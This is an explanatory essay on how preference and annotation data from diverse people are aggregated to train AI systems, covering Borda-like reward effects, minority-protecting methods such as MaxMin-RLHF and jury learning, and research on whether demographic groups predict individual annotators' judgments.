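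The proof rests on the condition that the scores must meet when the fit is as good as possible. For every output i,

sum over all rivals j of the predicted P(i preferred to j) = sum over all rivals j of the observed share preferring i to j

If the two sides differed, slightly raising or lowering rᵢ would improve the fit. Now take two outputs with different scores. The higher-scoring one has a better predicted chance of beating every other output, and is also predicted to win more often when the two are compared with each other, so its left-hand sum is larger. Its right-hand sum must then be larger too, which means it has the higher average win rate in the annotators' actual choices. The theorem assumes unlimited data and that annotators compare every pair equally often.

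Suppose the chatbot can tell a sharp joke (A), tell a mild joke (B) or refuse (C). Of the annotators, 55% rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A.

| Output | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sharp joke | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B, mild joke | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C, refusal | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

The mild joke gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers the sharp joke to each of the others. B's fitted Bradley–Terry score is about 0.53 higher than A's. With a uniform starting model and a β of 0.1, the chatbot would tell the mild joke more than 99% of the time.

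This is arguably a good result, because nobody ranks the mild joke last, while 45% rank the sharp one last. Pooled training favours a compromise here, so it does not always follow the majority.

But the compromise wins only because the options include the refusal, which nobody ranks first. If annotators had compared only the two jokes, the sharp one would have won by 55 to 45. The developer can therefore change the winner by changing which other outputs annotators see, without changing anyone's opinion.

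Borda count can also reward dishonest voting. If the 55% pretended to prefer a refusal to a mild joke, the average win rates would become 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.50 for C, and the sharp joke they prefer would win. An annotator who sees scattered pairs and doesn't know how others are voting would struggle to plan this, but an organised group could do it.

### How strongly people feel

A comparison records which output someone prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users say they would rather see something other than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less. This slightly improves the service for the majority, but poorer students may miss information they need to afford college.

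Suppose seeing a piece of information makes 80% of users worse off by one unit and 20% better off by ten. Showing it would produce an average gain of 1.2 units per user, but 80% of users would vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking of outputs by average benefit from comparisons alone. Asking people to rate outputs on a scale would help if one person's ten means roughly the same as another's.

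They acknowledge that giving more weight to strong feelings could also hand control to whoever has the most extreme preferences. The student who can't afford college and the believer who receives threats after a joke circulates both have strong feelings, but so does someone who is furious that other people joke about religion at all.

### Keeping the disagreement

A developer who wants to protect the minority could start by training on the full split of votes instead of the majority label. The moderation filter would then learn to predict that about 60% of annotators object to the joke.

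Siththaranjan and colleagues apply a similar idea to reward models. In distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each output a range of scores instead of a single one, and a wide range suggests hidden context. They tested this on Anthropic data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, and did not give the reward model information about which criterion each annotator had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response to the safe one 25% of the time. Judging each response by the bottom of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful responses fell only from 68% to 66%.

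Using the lowest ratings as the training signal favours the annotators who like an output least. This is sensible when the output might help someone hurt people, but for humour it would let the most easily offended annotators decide what is acceptable for everyone.

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement in their experiment with Americans and Germans. Each of the 1,095 participants read five chatbot responses to prompts about gender and rated each one on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1.

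| How they handled disagreement | What went into training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every person's rating | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Majority | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Random | One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Consensus | Only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

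Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. However, the training sets differed in size. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many examples as keeping one per response, and requiring consensus leaves only about one response in seven.

Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both give one label per response, and averaging still did much better. When three people use a five-point scale, they will often choose three different points. The majority label is then a random pick, which may be why majority voting did barely better than taking one person's rating. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, so the experiment is better evidence for recording how strongly people object than for preserving each separate opinion.

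Lower toxicity also does not necessarily mean better representation. GPT-4o-mini applied one standard of toxicity to every model, and nobody asked the participants in the minority whether the trained models suited them better.

The same experiment varied whose ratings went into training. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. Toxicity was 0.035 lower with women's ratings than with men's. That is about half the 0.071 gap between averaging and majority voting, so the rule for combining ratings can matter more than the choice of whom to recruit.

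The differences between participants were modest. The paper reports that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did, but this figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, which means that if half of women called a response toxic, about 45% of men would. Whether participants lived in Germany or the United States made no statistically significant difference to any of the five ratings.

### Putting the worst-off group first

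A single reward model fits the average of all groups' preferences, weighted by how many annotators each group supplies. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proved a lower limit on how much a group loses compared with having a model trained for it alone, and this limit rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences become more distinctive. Xu and colleagues call a loss of this kind minority regret and suggest that developers measure it.

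Chakraborty and colleagues propose training a separate reward model for each group and then improving the chatbot for whichever group is currently worst off. Their method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The developer has to set the number of groups but doesn't need to know in advance who belongs to each one.

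They first showed the problem by training GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. Four-fifths of the preference data favoured positive reviews and one-fifth favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF made the reviews positive but not short, whereas the new method made them both.

In a larger test, the researchers had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with differing preferences. With equal numbers from each group, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance. A chatbot trained on this unbalanced data beat the untrained version 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With the worst-off-first method, the chatbot won 57.5% of the time by the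 majority's standards and 60% by the minority's.

The majority lost nothing in that comparison, which is encouraging, but the test was easy. The researchers had created exactly two groups and set the method to look for two. One response could also satisfy both groups, since a review can be both positive and short, whereas a chatbot can't satisfy both people who want it to tell a joke and people who want it to refuse. The evaluation used only 50 test prompts, and GPT-4 judged the results.

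*MPO* (2025) relates this method to a more familiar one, in which the developer adds up the groups' rewards using fixed weights. Putting the worst-off group first is like setting the weights to whatever values make the total lowest. The developer doesn't have to choose the weights, but the method requires comparing rewards across groups. Bradley–Terry scores are poorly suited to that because only the differences between them matter. Adding 5 to every score in the believers' reward model would change none of its predictions, but it could change which group counts as worst off.

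The rule also takes no account of group size. If three annotators form a group of their own and detest every joke about religion, their reward counts as much as that of three thousand others. Someone who thinks fairness means protecting people from the worst outcomes may accept this, but someone who thinks every person's vote should count equally won't.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes explicit the choice of whose judgments count. The practitioner who builds a classifier specifies the makeup of an imaginary jury, say six women and six men, with four of the twelve from a group that the comments often target. The system draws many juries of that makeup from the annotators in its dataset, predicts how each juror would rate a new comment, averages the ratings within each jury and returns the median jury's verdict.

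Gordon and colleagues' jury system predicts how each annotator would rate a comment. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of about 17,000 rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. A standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for everyone, had an average error of 0.90 points when predicting an individual's rating. Adding the person's demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their own past ratings reduced it to 0.61. For Black annotators, the error was 1.12 points with the standard classifier and 0.65 with the jury system.

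The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the juries. These had 2.9 times the share of non-White members in the original dataset and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

The choice of jurors can also depend on the subject. For the joke about religion, the company could reserve half of the seats for religious people. The system can calculate the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict, which helps people check how much a decision depends on who is on the jury. Gordon and colleagues present their method as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". That qualification is important because a practitioner who had already decided on the verdict could use the same calculation to find a jury that would deliver it.

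In Coyne's terms, such a jury may provide evidence about what various people would think, but it has little authority of its own. The jurors never see or discuss the comment, and the practitioner can replace them at will. A minority on the jury still loses. The method does add a public record of who was on the jury, whereas under majority voting that choice is hidden in the recruitment of annotators.

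### Can one model serve several views?

A chatbot has more freedom than a filter, which must either allow or block each joke. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines three ways a single model can be pluralistic.

An Overton pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, either separately or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society regards as acceptable. If asked whether it is wrong to joke about religion, the model would set out the main positions, including a minority view if whoever defines the window considers it reasonable. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports an argument that ordinary training already allows some of this, because longer answers tend to include a few perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used separate models for different communities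 and another to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give the range by itself.

A steerable model adopts a perspective when somebody asks it to. In personalisation, for example, the model adapts to a single user's values. Steering can give a minority exactly what it wants, but it does nothing for users who never state a preference, and it doesn't protect a classmate whom a user wants to mock.

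A distributional model gives different answers in the proportions found in a chosen population. If 60% of that population would tell the sharp joke, the model tells it 60% of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey but odd for serving users, because a believer who dislikes the sharp joke still has a 60% chance of getting it when she asks for a joke. The developer also has to choose the population, and the American public would give different proportions from the world's chatbot users.

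### Who draws the groups?

Majority voting and ordinary RLHF count every annotator equally, regardless of group, so each group's influence matches its share of the annotators. Whoever recruits the annotators therefore sets each group's weight, perhaps without meaning to. Coyne notes that weighting by group has little point if annotators merely extend the designers' judgment, but may be justified if they supply evidence or have authority.

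When a developer weights judgments by group, the result can depend on how the groups are defined. Suppose annotators are divided into believers and non-believers, and each group gets equal weight. Believers then have half the influence. If the developer splits believers into four denominations and leaves non-believers as a single group, believers have four-fifths of the influence, even though nobody's judgments have changed.

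Under the worst-off-first rule, splitting a group either lowers the minimum group average or leaves it unchanged, because a group's average always lies between those of its parts. Finer divisions therefore reveal people whom a broad category had hidden, but they also give more people something close to a veto. If each annotator is treated as a separate group, the least satisfied one decides the outcome.

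Developers can cluster people by their answers without naming the groups, but they must still choose how many groups to look for, and they need many answers from each person. Without enough answers, they fall back on the categories in their datasets. The dataset behind the simulated juries recorded annotators' race, gender, age and politics, and whether religion was important in their lives. But two equally devout people can still vote differently on the joke.

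## Why are demographic groups used to stand for values?

If a dataset includes any information about its annotators, it usually gives their age, gender, race or country, and seldom their values. A company that wants to know whether its annotators and users have similar views on religious jokes therefore has to rely on these categories. A demographic category used in place of information about a person's values is called a demographic proxy.

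Demographic categories are convenient. Asking someone's age takes a few seconds, and sites that supply annotators often have the answer already. Different projects ask much the same demographic questions, so a company can compare its annotators with those of another dataset or with a national census. A census can show how many people are over 65, but not how many think the sacred should be protected from ridicule. The law uses these categories too. Britain's Equality Act 2010, for example, protects nine characteristics, including age, sex, race, and religion or belief. A company worried about breaking this law has to check how its filter treats people in those groups, however much it knows about their values.

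### Who notices a harm first

Another, less bureaucratic argument is that people who often suffer a harm learn to recognise it. *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (Mansbridge, 1999) gives an example from the US Senate. In 1993 Senator Jesse Helms tried to use an amendment to an unrelated bill to renew a patent on the emblem of the United Daughters of the Confederacy, which featured the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, objected and changed enough colleagues' minds to defeat it. Mansbridge argues that without her the amendment would have passed unnoticed. Her voters could hardly have chosen her for her position on the patent, since she had almost certainly never mentioned it in her campaign.

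As Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) point out in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, sometimes only annotators from the targeted minority recognise a coded insult, so a pool of ten may produce only one vote to remove the post, or none.

This is the standpoint argument that Coyne applies to annotators. The political theorist Young makes a broader version of it in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*. She argues that when people in different social positions share their experiences, they correct the biases of whichever group usually defines the problem, and everyone learns more about how society works, even if the minority is sometimes wrong.

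To be better than other people at spotting harm against their group, members of a demographic group must have been exposed to that harm, and membership is only a rough guide to exposure. For example, a religious person whose faith nobody mocks may be no better at spotting anti-religious abuse than an atheist who has moderated a religious forum for ten years.

### Whose survey answers did early models match?

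Demographic categories also let researchers check whom a model leaves out. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked thousands of Americans and named the set OpinionQA. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer, and compared the results with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups within it.

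Their score for a question with N ordered answers is

1 − (average number of steps between the two sets of answers) / (N − 1)

where the steps are the fewest needed to turn one set into the other. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

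All 60 groups matched the American public better than any model did. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Models trained only to predict text were closest to people with low incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes.

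OpenAI's later model text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF, matched both liberals and very conservative people less well than the text-prediction model davinci. The score with liberals fell from 0.774 to 0.721, and the score with very conservative people fell further, from 0.772 to 0.661, so the scores don't show that feedback moved the models towards liberals. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one answer, such as more than 99% on approval of Joe Biden, so it could not match the spread of opinion within any group.

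All nine models poorly matched the views of people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. The choice of annotators may explain the mismatch with older people, since InstructGPT had almost no annotators over 65, but Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI had not published who rated the outputs for its commercial models. The models' political lean also varied by topic. Even the generally liberal models were closest to conservatives on religion.

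All nine models tested are now obsolete, the survey covered only Americans, and answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict how a chatbot responds in conversation. Researchers have since measured newer models in other ways.

### What happens when different people choose?

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to recruit a wider range of people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They hired 1,500 English speakers online in late 2023. For Britain and the United States, they sought samples of at least 300 people that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas to give each region of the world a similar number of participants. The participants were born in 75 countries, but too many were still White, Western and educated, and even the British and American samples didn't match the census perfectly.

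Participants described themselves and their values, then talked with some of 21 models about subjects they chose. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to simulate letting different groups choose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a representative sample, or 100 people who were all men, all White or all aged 45 and over. Each group chose the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers checked how well it suited everyone else.

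Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. In the United States, groups made up only of men also chose models that the population liked less than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size. But groups of 100 White people chose models that the population liked more, on average, than those chosen by representative groups of 100. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would have concluded that it should stop recruiting minorities, even though the all-White groups' choices left non-White participants worse off. The all-White groups presumably did better on average because White people are the majority, so their choices reflect majority taste more reliably.

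No choice of group could have satisfied everyone. Participants in the American sample chose the most popular model only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

### Recruiting, auditing and predicting

PRISM used demographics to recruit a varied pool of participants and to audit whether a choice served some groups worse than others. Developers may also use demographics to represent or predict what a particular person values. Success at recruiting and auditing doesn't show that demographics will work for this purpose.

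Suppose half of a country is religious, and the company with the moderation filter recruits 100 believers and 100 non-believers. The pool matches the country on religion, as intended. The joke offends 60 of the believers and 30 of the non-believers. Only 90 of the 200 vote for removal, so the filter leaves the joke up. An audit then shows that this decision goes against 60% of believers but only 30% of non-believers, which is useful to know.

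When a new user ticks the box marked "religious", the company's best guess is that the joke will offend her, with a 40% chance of being wrong. Across all users, guessing by religion would be right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for assuming that nobody is offended. Recruiting 20,000 annotators instead of 200 would make the company more certain of the 60% and 30% figures, but it would not improve the guess about this user.

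The ecological fallacy is inferring something about an individual from a fact about their group, such as assuming that a believer is offended because most believers are.

The same gap can appear in real projects. For *P1SCO*, Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) recruited 543 people, roughly balanced by gender and nationality, to label the social purposes of online comments, such as giving support or starting a conflict. Demographics had only modest effects on the labels, and the platform a comment came from mattered more.

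Audits can miss disagreement between groups if they combine ratings from different comments. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, the combined ratings will show the same mixture for each gender. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos demonstrate this with simulated ratings and recommend analysing comments one at a time before looking for a pattern. They estimate that a reliable analysis may need up to 20 annotators per comment, whereas many datasets have three to five. In the four real datasets they studied, gender and race consistently explained part of the polarisation, meaning the tendency of ratings to cluster around opposing positions. In the two datasets with only about five ratings per comment, some polarisation remained however they divided the annotators.

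### Looking like people and acting for them

Descriptive representation means being represented by people who share one's social characteristics or experience. Political theorists were debating it long before AI developers began recruiting annotators, and the usual starting point is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Young (2006), in *Representação política, identidade e minorias*, a Portuguese translation of a chapter from her book *Inclusion and Democracy*, discusses Pitkin's analysis of what makes someone a representative. A representative may be authorised to act for people, be accountable to them afterwards, or resemble them. Pitkin thought that resemblance alone left out the activity of representing, which involves using one's own judgment while anticipating what the people represented would want.

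By this standard, a pool of annotators that matches the census represents the public only in the sense of resembling it, because no member of the public authorised the annotators or can call them to account. Young makes the same objection to randomly chosen citizens' panels. She thinks the panels can bring in a useful range of viewpoints but aren't properly political representatives, because they have no active connection with a constituency. This objection is a problem for Coyne's idea of annotators as a mini-legislature.

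Anne Phillips gives a better reason to care about who is present. *The Politics of Presence* (1995) contrasts a politics of ideas, concerned with which views get a hearing, with a politics in which it also matters who is present. Mansbridge draws on Phillips's arguments that parties offer ideas in packages, which can exclude concerns no party has taken up, and that newcomers can widen the range of policies considered. As Young notes, Phillips accepts that a belief in political equality doesn't by itself justify special representation for groups.

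Annotation guidelines also come as packages. If the company asks only whether a joke is "offensive", a believer who thinks the real problem is that the platform shows it to grieving families can't say so. Recruiting her brings little benefit unless she can also change the question.

### When resemblance helps

Mansbridge's answer to the question in her title is a conditional yes. She thinks descriptive representation is most worth its costs in four situations:

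- *Distrust.* People may speak more freely to a representative with similar experiences. Mansbridge cites research by Claudine Gay, who found that Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative in Congress if that person was Black. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women and found no such effect.
- *Interests not yet articulated.* When an issue is new, voters can't choose a candidate for her position on it, so shared experience may be the best available clue to how she will react. The flag amendment was such an issue.
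- *Social standing.* If a society once treated a group as unfit to rule, seeing its members in office changes what everybody thinks the group can do.
- *Legitimacy.* Members of a group that the political system has shut out may be readier to accept its decisions when they see people like themselves taking part.

The benefits for social standing and legitimacy hardly apply to annotation, because the public never sees the annotators. Trust may help when a company interviews people about what harms them, but not much when they click on a label. The argument about new issues fits annotation best, because chatbots keep producing kinds of output for which nobody has a settled policy.

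But Mansbridge also argues that descriptive representation matters far more when representatives deliberate than when they only vote. A right-handed politician who fears losing the next election can vote in left-handers' interests as well as a left-handed one could. Moseley-Braun changed the result because she could explain the problem to the 99 other senators. If the senators had been annotators working separately, she would have supplied one dissenting label out of a hundred, and the majority would have approved the flag. A company that wants to benefit from knowledge like hers has to let annotators explain their labels and assign someone to read the explanations.

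One well-placed person may be enough to raise an issue, but Mansbridge gives two reasons for including more: people may not voice an unpopular view until others like them are present, and members of a group disagree with one another. The company should therefore recruit several believers with different views.

### The cost of assuming that a group is alike

Mansbridge considers the greatest drawback of choosing representatives by group to be essentialism, the belief that all members of a group share an essential identity that no outsider has. This belief allows the group's dominant members to stand for the rest. She notes that feminist organisations appealing to "sisterhood" mostly described the concerns of White middle-class women. A filter trained on "the religious view" could similarly treat the views of larger denominations as those of small ones.

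Voters may also be less watchful of a representative who looks like them, because they may assume that person is serving their interests. A company that advertises the diversity of its annotators could benefit from the same assumption. Mansbridge (2015), in *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, adds that attention to legislators' backgrounds can distract from whether they are able and willing to promote good policies.

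Mansbridge's remedy is to give a specific historical reason for including a group and to use flexible measures rather than permanent quotas. Mansbridge (2023) repeats that the effort should vary with need. For annotation, this suggests choosing groups by their exposure to the harm in question, instead of using the same five demographic categories for every task.

### A shared perspective is not a shared opinion

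Young tries to keep the benefits of group representation without assuming that a group's members agree. She distinguishes three things a representative can represent. Interests are what people need in order to reach their goals. Opinions are the principles, values and priorities behind their judgments about what should be done. A social perspective is how people look at events because of their position in society, including the experiences they start from and the questions they think to ask.

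Young's example is the *Pittsburgh Courier*, an African American newspaper. Its opinion pages ranged from the libertarian far right to the socialist far left, but its choice of stories and the questions it asked about them expressed a recognisably African American perspective. Young also describes how women in Congress demanded an inquiry when several female aides accused Senator Robert Packwood of sexual harassment in 1992. The congresswomen had different political values and disagreed about whether he was guilty, but they agreed that the accusations were serious, while many of their male colleagues at first did not see them that way.

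In Young's terms, values are opinions, and membership of a social group mainly indicates a person's perspective. A perspective gives people starting points for a discussion but rarely determines what they conclude. This is a good reason to recruit annotators from groups that a company might otherwise overlook, especially when it is deciding what to ask. It is a much weaker reason to predict annotators' answers from their group, because a judgment that something is "offensive" or "not offensive" is a conclusion.

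The political theorist Melissa Williams objects that the distinction isn't so sharp, because a shared perspective limits how members of a group can interpret their interests. Young agrees that a perspective helps people work out what is good for them, but replies that people in similar positions still discover many interests they don't share. If Williams is right, a developer who knows someone's group should be able to infer something about that person's judgments, but would need data to find out how much.

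## How well does a person's demographic group predict their judgments?

Several projects have published every annotator's ratings along with their age, gender, race or country, so researchers can measure how well a person's group predicts their ratings. They have found real differences between groups, but knowing someone's group helps very little in predicting how that person will rate a given item.

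The sociologist W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) is the classic warning against drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. Robinson used American census figures to correlate being born abroad with being illiterate. Across individuals the correlation was 0.118, so immigrants were slightly more likely than other people to be illiterate. Across states it was −0.526, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Both figures were correct, and they differed because immigrants tended to settle in states where most of the native-born could read. Someone who had only the state figures would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more likely than other people to be literate.

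The company with the moderation filter could make this mistake by comparing countries. If it receives fewer complaints about religious jokes from countries that are more religious, it might conclude that believers mind the jokes less, when people in those countries may post fewer of them.

Using datasets that record who gave each rating avoids Robinson's reversal, but people can still commit the ecological fallacy in its everyday sense by assuming that each member of a group shares the group's leaning.

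### What a ten-point gap reveals

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B read the same text, and 60 people in A and 50 in B find it offensive. Chance could easily produce a ten-point gap between samples of this size, so suppose also that larger samples show the same gap.

If each "offensive" counts as 1 and each "not offensive" as 0, the overall average is 0.55, and the variance, which measures how spread out the answers are, is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Each group's average is 0.05 away from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. Group membership therefore explains about 1% of the variation (0.0025 / 0.2475), and the other 99% is between people in the same group.

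Knowing the group doesn't help the company guess an individual's answer either. Its best guess for anyone in A is "offensive", which is right 60 times. For B, either guess is right 50 times. That makes 110 correct guesses out of 200, or 55%, the same as guessing "offensive" for everybody.

A figure like 1% can make a gap sound more trivial than it is. When two groups are the same size and opinion is fairly evenly split, the share of variance explained is roughly the square of the gap, so a 10-point gap explains about 1% and a 25-point gap about 6%. The 30-point gap between believers and non-believers in the earlier example explains about 9%, yet knowing which group each person belonged to raised the accuracy of the company's guesses from 55% to 65%. If A and B each had a million members, the 10-point gap would mean 100,000 more offended people in A than in B.

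### Three parts of a judgment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, describe each judgment as a sum:

judgment = item baseline + demographic deviation + individual residual

The baseline is the share of a broad pool of people who would find the text offensive. The deviation is how far people with the annotator's demographic profile differ from that baseline on this particular text. The residual is what remains of the annotator's judgment after subtracting both. In the example, the baseline is 0.55 and the deviation for group A is +0.05. A member of A who says "offensive" has a judgment of 1 and a residual of 0.40, while one who says "not offensive" has a judgment of 0 and a residual of −0.60. Both residuals are much larger in magnitude than the deviation.

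Wang and colleagues measured how much of the disagreement about each text they could attribute to a single demographic category, such as age or race, in three datasets:

| Dataset | What people judged | Average ratings per item | Most that any one category explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Safety of chatbot conversations | 81.0 | 1.7% |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of online comments | 32.6 | 6.2% |
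| POPQUORN | Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 8.7 | 2.6% |

D3CODE's higher figure may reflect country and region, which are not among the categories for the other two datasets.

Across the datasets, two annotators agreed on a label 63% to 71% of the time, and sharing a demographic group raised agreement by at most 3.1 percentage points. In the two-group example, the equivalent increase is one point.

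Each of these figures covers only one category, and several categories together could explain more. But earlier work also suggests that demographics explain little. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Hu and Collier of several language datasets, in which annotators' characteristics alone always explained less than 10% of the variance. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets that reached a similar conclusion even after including income and political leaning.

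### Learning about a group or recognising a person

Demographics that explain only a small share of variance might still be useful if a model could learn how each group tends to judge. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this on five tasks, including rating how polite an email is and how offensive a comment is. Their data contained 147,648 ratings that 2,614 annotators in the United States gave to 21,632 texts. They trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, to predict how a particular person rated a particular text.

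One version of the model received only the text. A second also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and an arbitrary number identifying the annotator, and a fourth received all of this information. The researchers trained each version 30 times with different random starting points to make sure that small differences between the versions were reliable.

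Demographics helped a little on every task when the model predicted how annotators it had already seen would rate new texts. The identifying number helped much more, and adding demographics to it brought almost no further gain. The number contains no information about anyone's background, so the model must have used it to learn each person's habits from their other ratings.

The researchers then tested the model only on annotators who were not in its training data. If the model had learned how groups such as older women or Black graduates tend to judge, demographic information should still have improved its predictions. This information made almost no difference on any of the five tasks.

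Orlikowski and colleagues found an explanation by comparing annotators who had a unique combination of demographic attributes with those who had a common one. Demographics improved predictions for the first group but brought no consistent gain for the second. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, so the model can learn that she rates most emails as polite without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

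The same thing may have contributed to the modest gain that the jury system described earlier got from annotators' demographic groups. Its dataset has about 17,000 annotators and, by a later count, 2,535 combinations of attributes. That is an average of roughly seven people per combination, so many combinations must have fewer.

In an experiment published in 2023, Matthias Orlikowski and three co-authors gave a neural network separate layers for different demographic groups. This did not significantly improve its predictions, and they connected the result to the ecological fallacy. But the network handled each attribute separately, so it could have missed patterns that appear only when attributes combine. The 2025 experiment gave the model all four attributes at once and still found no patterns that carried over to new people.

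Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found the opposite, with demographics improving predictions of individual ratings and identifying numbers making them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues also point out that their own result may be due more to the small effect of demographics on most texts than to limits on what language models can learn.

### Why averages reveal more

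Wang and colleagues argue that researchers have underestimated how useful demographics are by testing them on the hardest task. Wang's team had models judge comments with and without the annotator's demographic profile, then compared the predictions with individual ratings, each group's average and the average of all annotators.

The profile barely helped the models predict individuals' judgments. Nine models that received only instructions averaged 58.7% accuracy without the profile and 58.9% with it, when guessing would score 50%. Asking them to reason about how someone with that profile might react to the text gave 58.8%. Four models with additional training did slightly worse with the profile than without it.

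The results for averages were better. When Wang and colleagues averaged the nine models' predictions within each demographic group, the profile reduced the squared error from 0.263 to 0.230. For the whole pool of annotators, it reduced the error from 0.191 to 0.132, or to 0.128 with reasoning. The specially trained models' error also fell, from 0.120 to 0.075 with reasoning.

The mathematics explains how a signal can be invisible in individuals and clear in averages. Suppose each person's residual has variance σ² and is independent of everyone else's. When a model predicts the average judgment of n people, then

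expected squared error = error in the predictable part + σ²/n

Demographics can reduce only the first term. In the two-group example, σ² is about 0.245 and the squared demographic deviation is 0.0025, so for one person the noise is about a hundred times as large as the signal. Averaging 100 people reduces the noise to 0.00245, about the same size as the signal, which makes the group's lean visible. But this works only if the residuals are independent. If many of the annotators came from the same online forum, that forum's habits would remain in the average.

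The argument is sound, but the experiment probably overstates how much the models had learned about groups. A model without profiles receives the same input for every annotator of a comment, so it should give the same yes or no each time, and its predicted share of objectors will be 0% or 100%. If the true share is 40%, a model whose answers vary from person to person can come closer even if its profiles are wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to a similar effect. For 37.1% of the items, models without profiles estimated that under 10% of people would object. With profiles and reasoning, this fell to 25.6%, closer to the true figure of 16.8%. Mentioning an annotator's background seems to make a model more likely to predict disagreement. Repeating the test with randomly assigned profiles would show how much of the improvement depends on accurate profiles.

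There is some evidence that the models contained information about the groups themselves. When they reasoned about the profile, their predictions partly matched which groups generally found texts more offensive. The models without additional training also did better than chance at identifying when a group would react unusually to a particular text, but by less than four percentage points.

### Race, gender and particular texts

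Averaging over many texts can hide large differences on a few. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by 50 points on one comment in fifty, perhaps because it contains a coded insult, and don't differ on the rest. Group membership would explain about 25% of the variation on that comment but only about 0.5% on average across all the comments.

For each comment, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos compared how polarised ratings were within a demographic group with how polarised they were within random groups of the same size. They then averaged the results over all the comments to get a score from −1 to 1. Ethnicity had a statistically significant effect in three of the four datasets. In one dataset of social media comments, the score for African American annotators was 0.207. Gender had an effect in two datasets, and in one of these the scores were 0.091 for men and −0.244 for women.

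Those effects are harder to interpret. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos take a positive score to mean that a group disagrees with everyone else, and a negative score to mean that its members disagree among themselves. But their printed formula gives a positive score when a group is more polarised internally than random groups are, which is the reverse. African American annotators also have a negative score in one dataset (−0.043) and a positive score in another from the same project (0.091). The highest score, 0.532 for transgender annotators, comes from only 31 data points. The study is good evidence that dividing annotators by race or gender differs from dividing them at random, but weaker evidence about which groups disagree with which.

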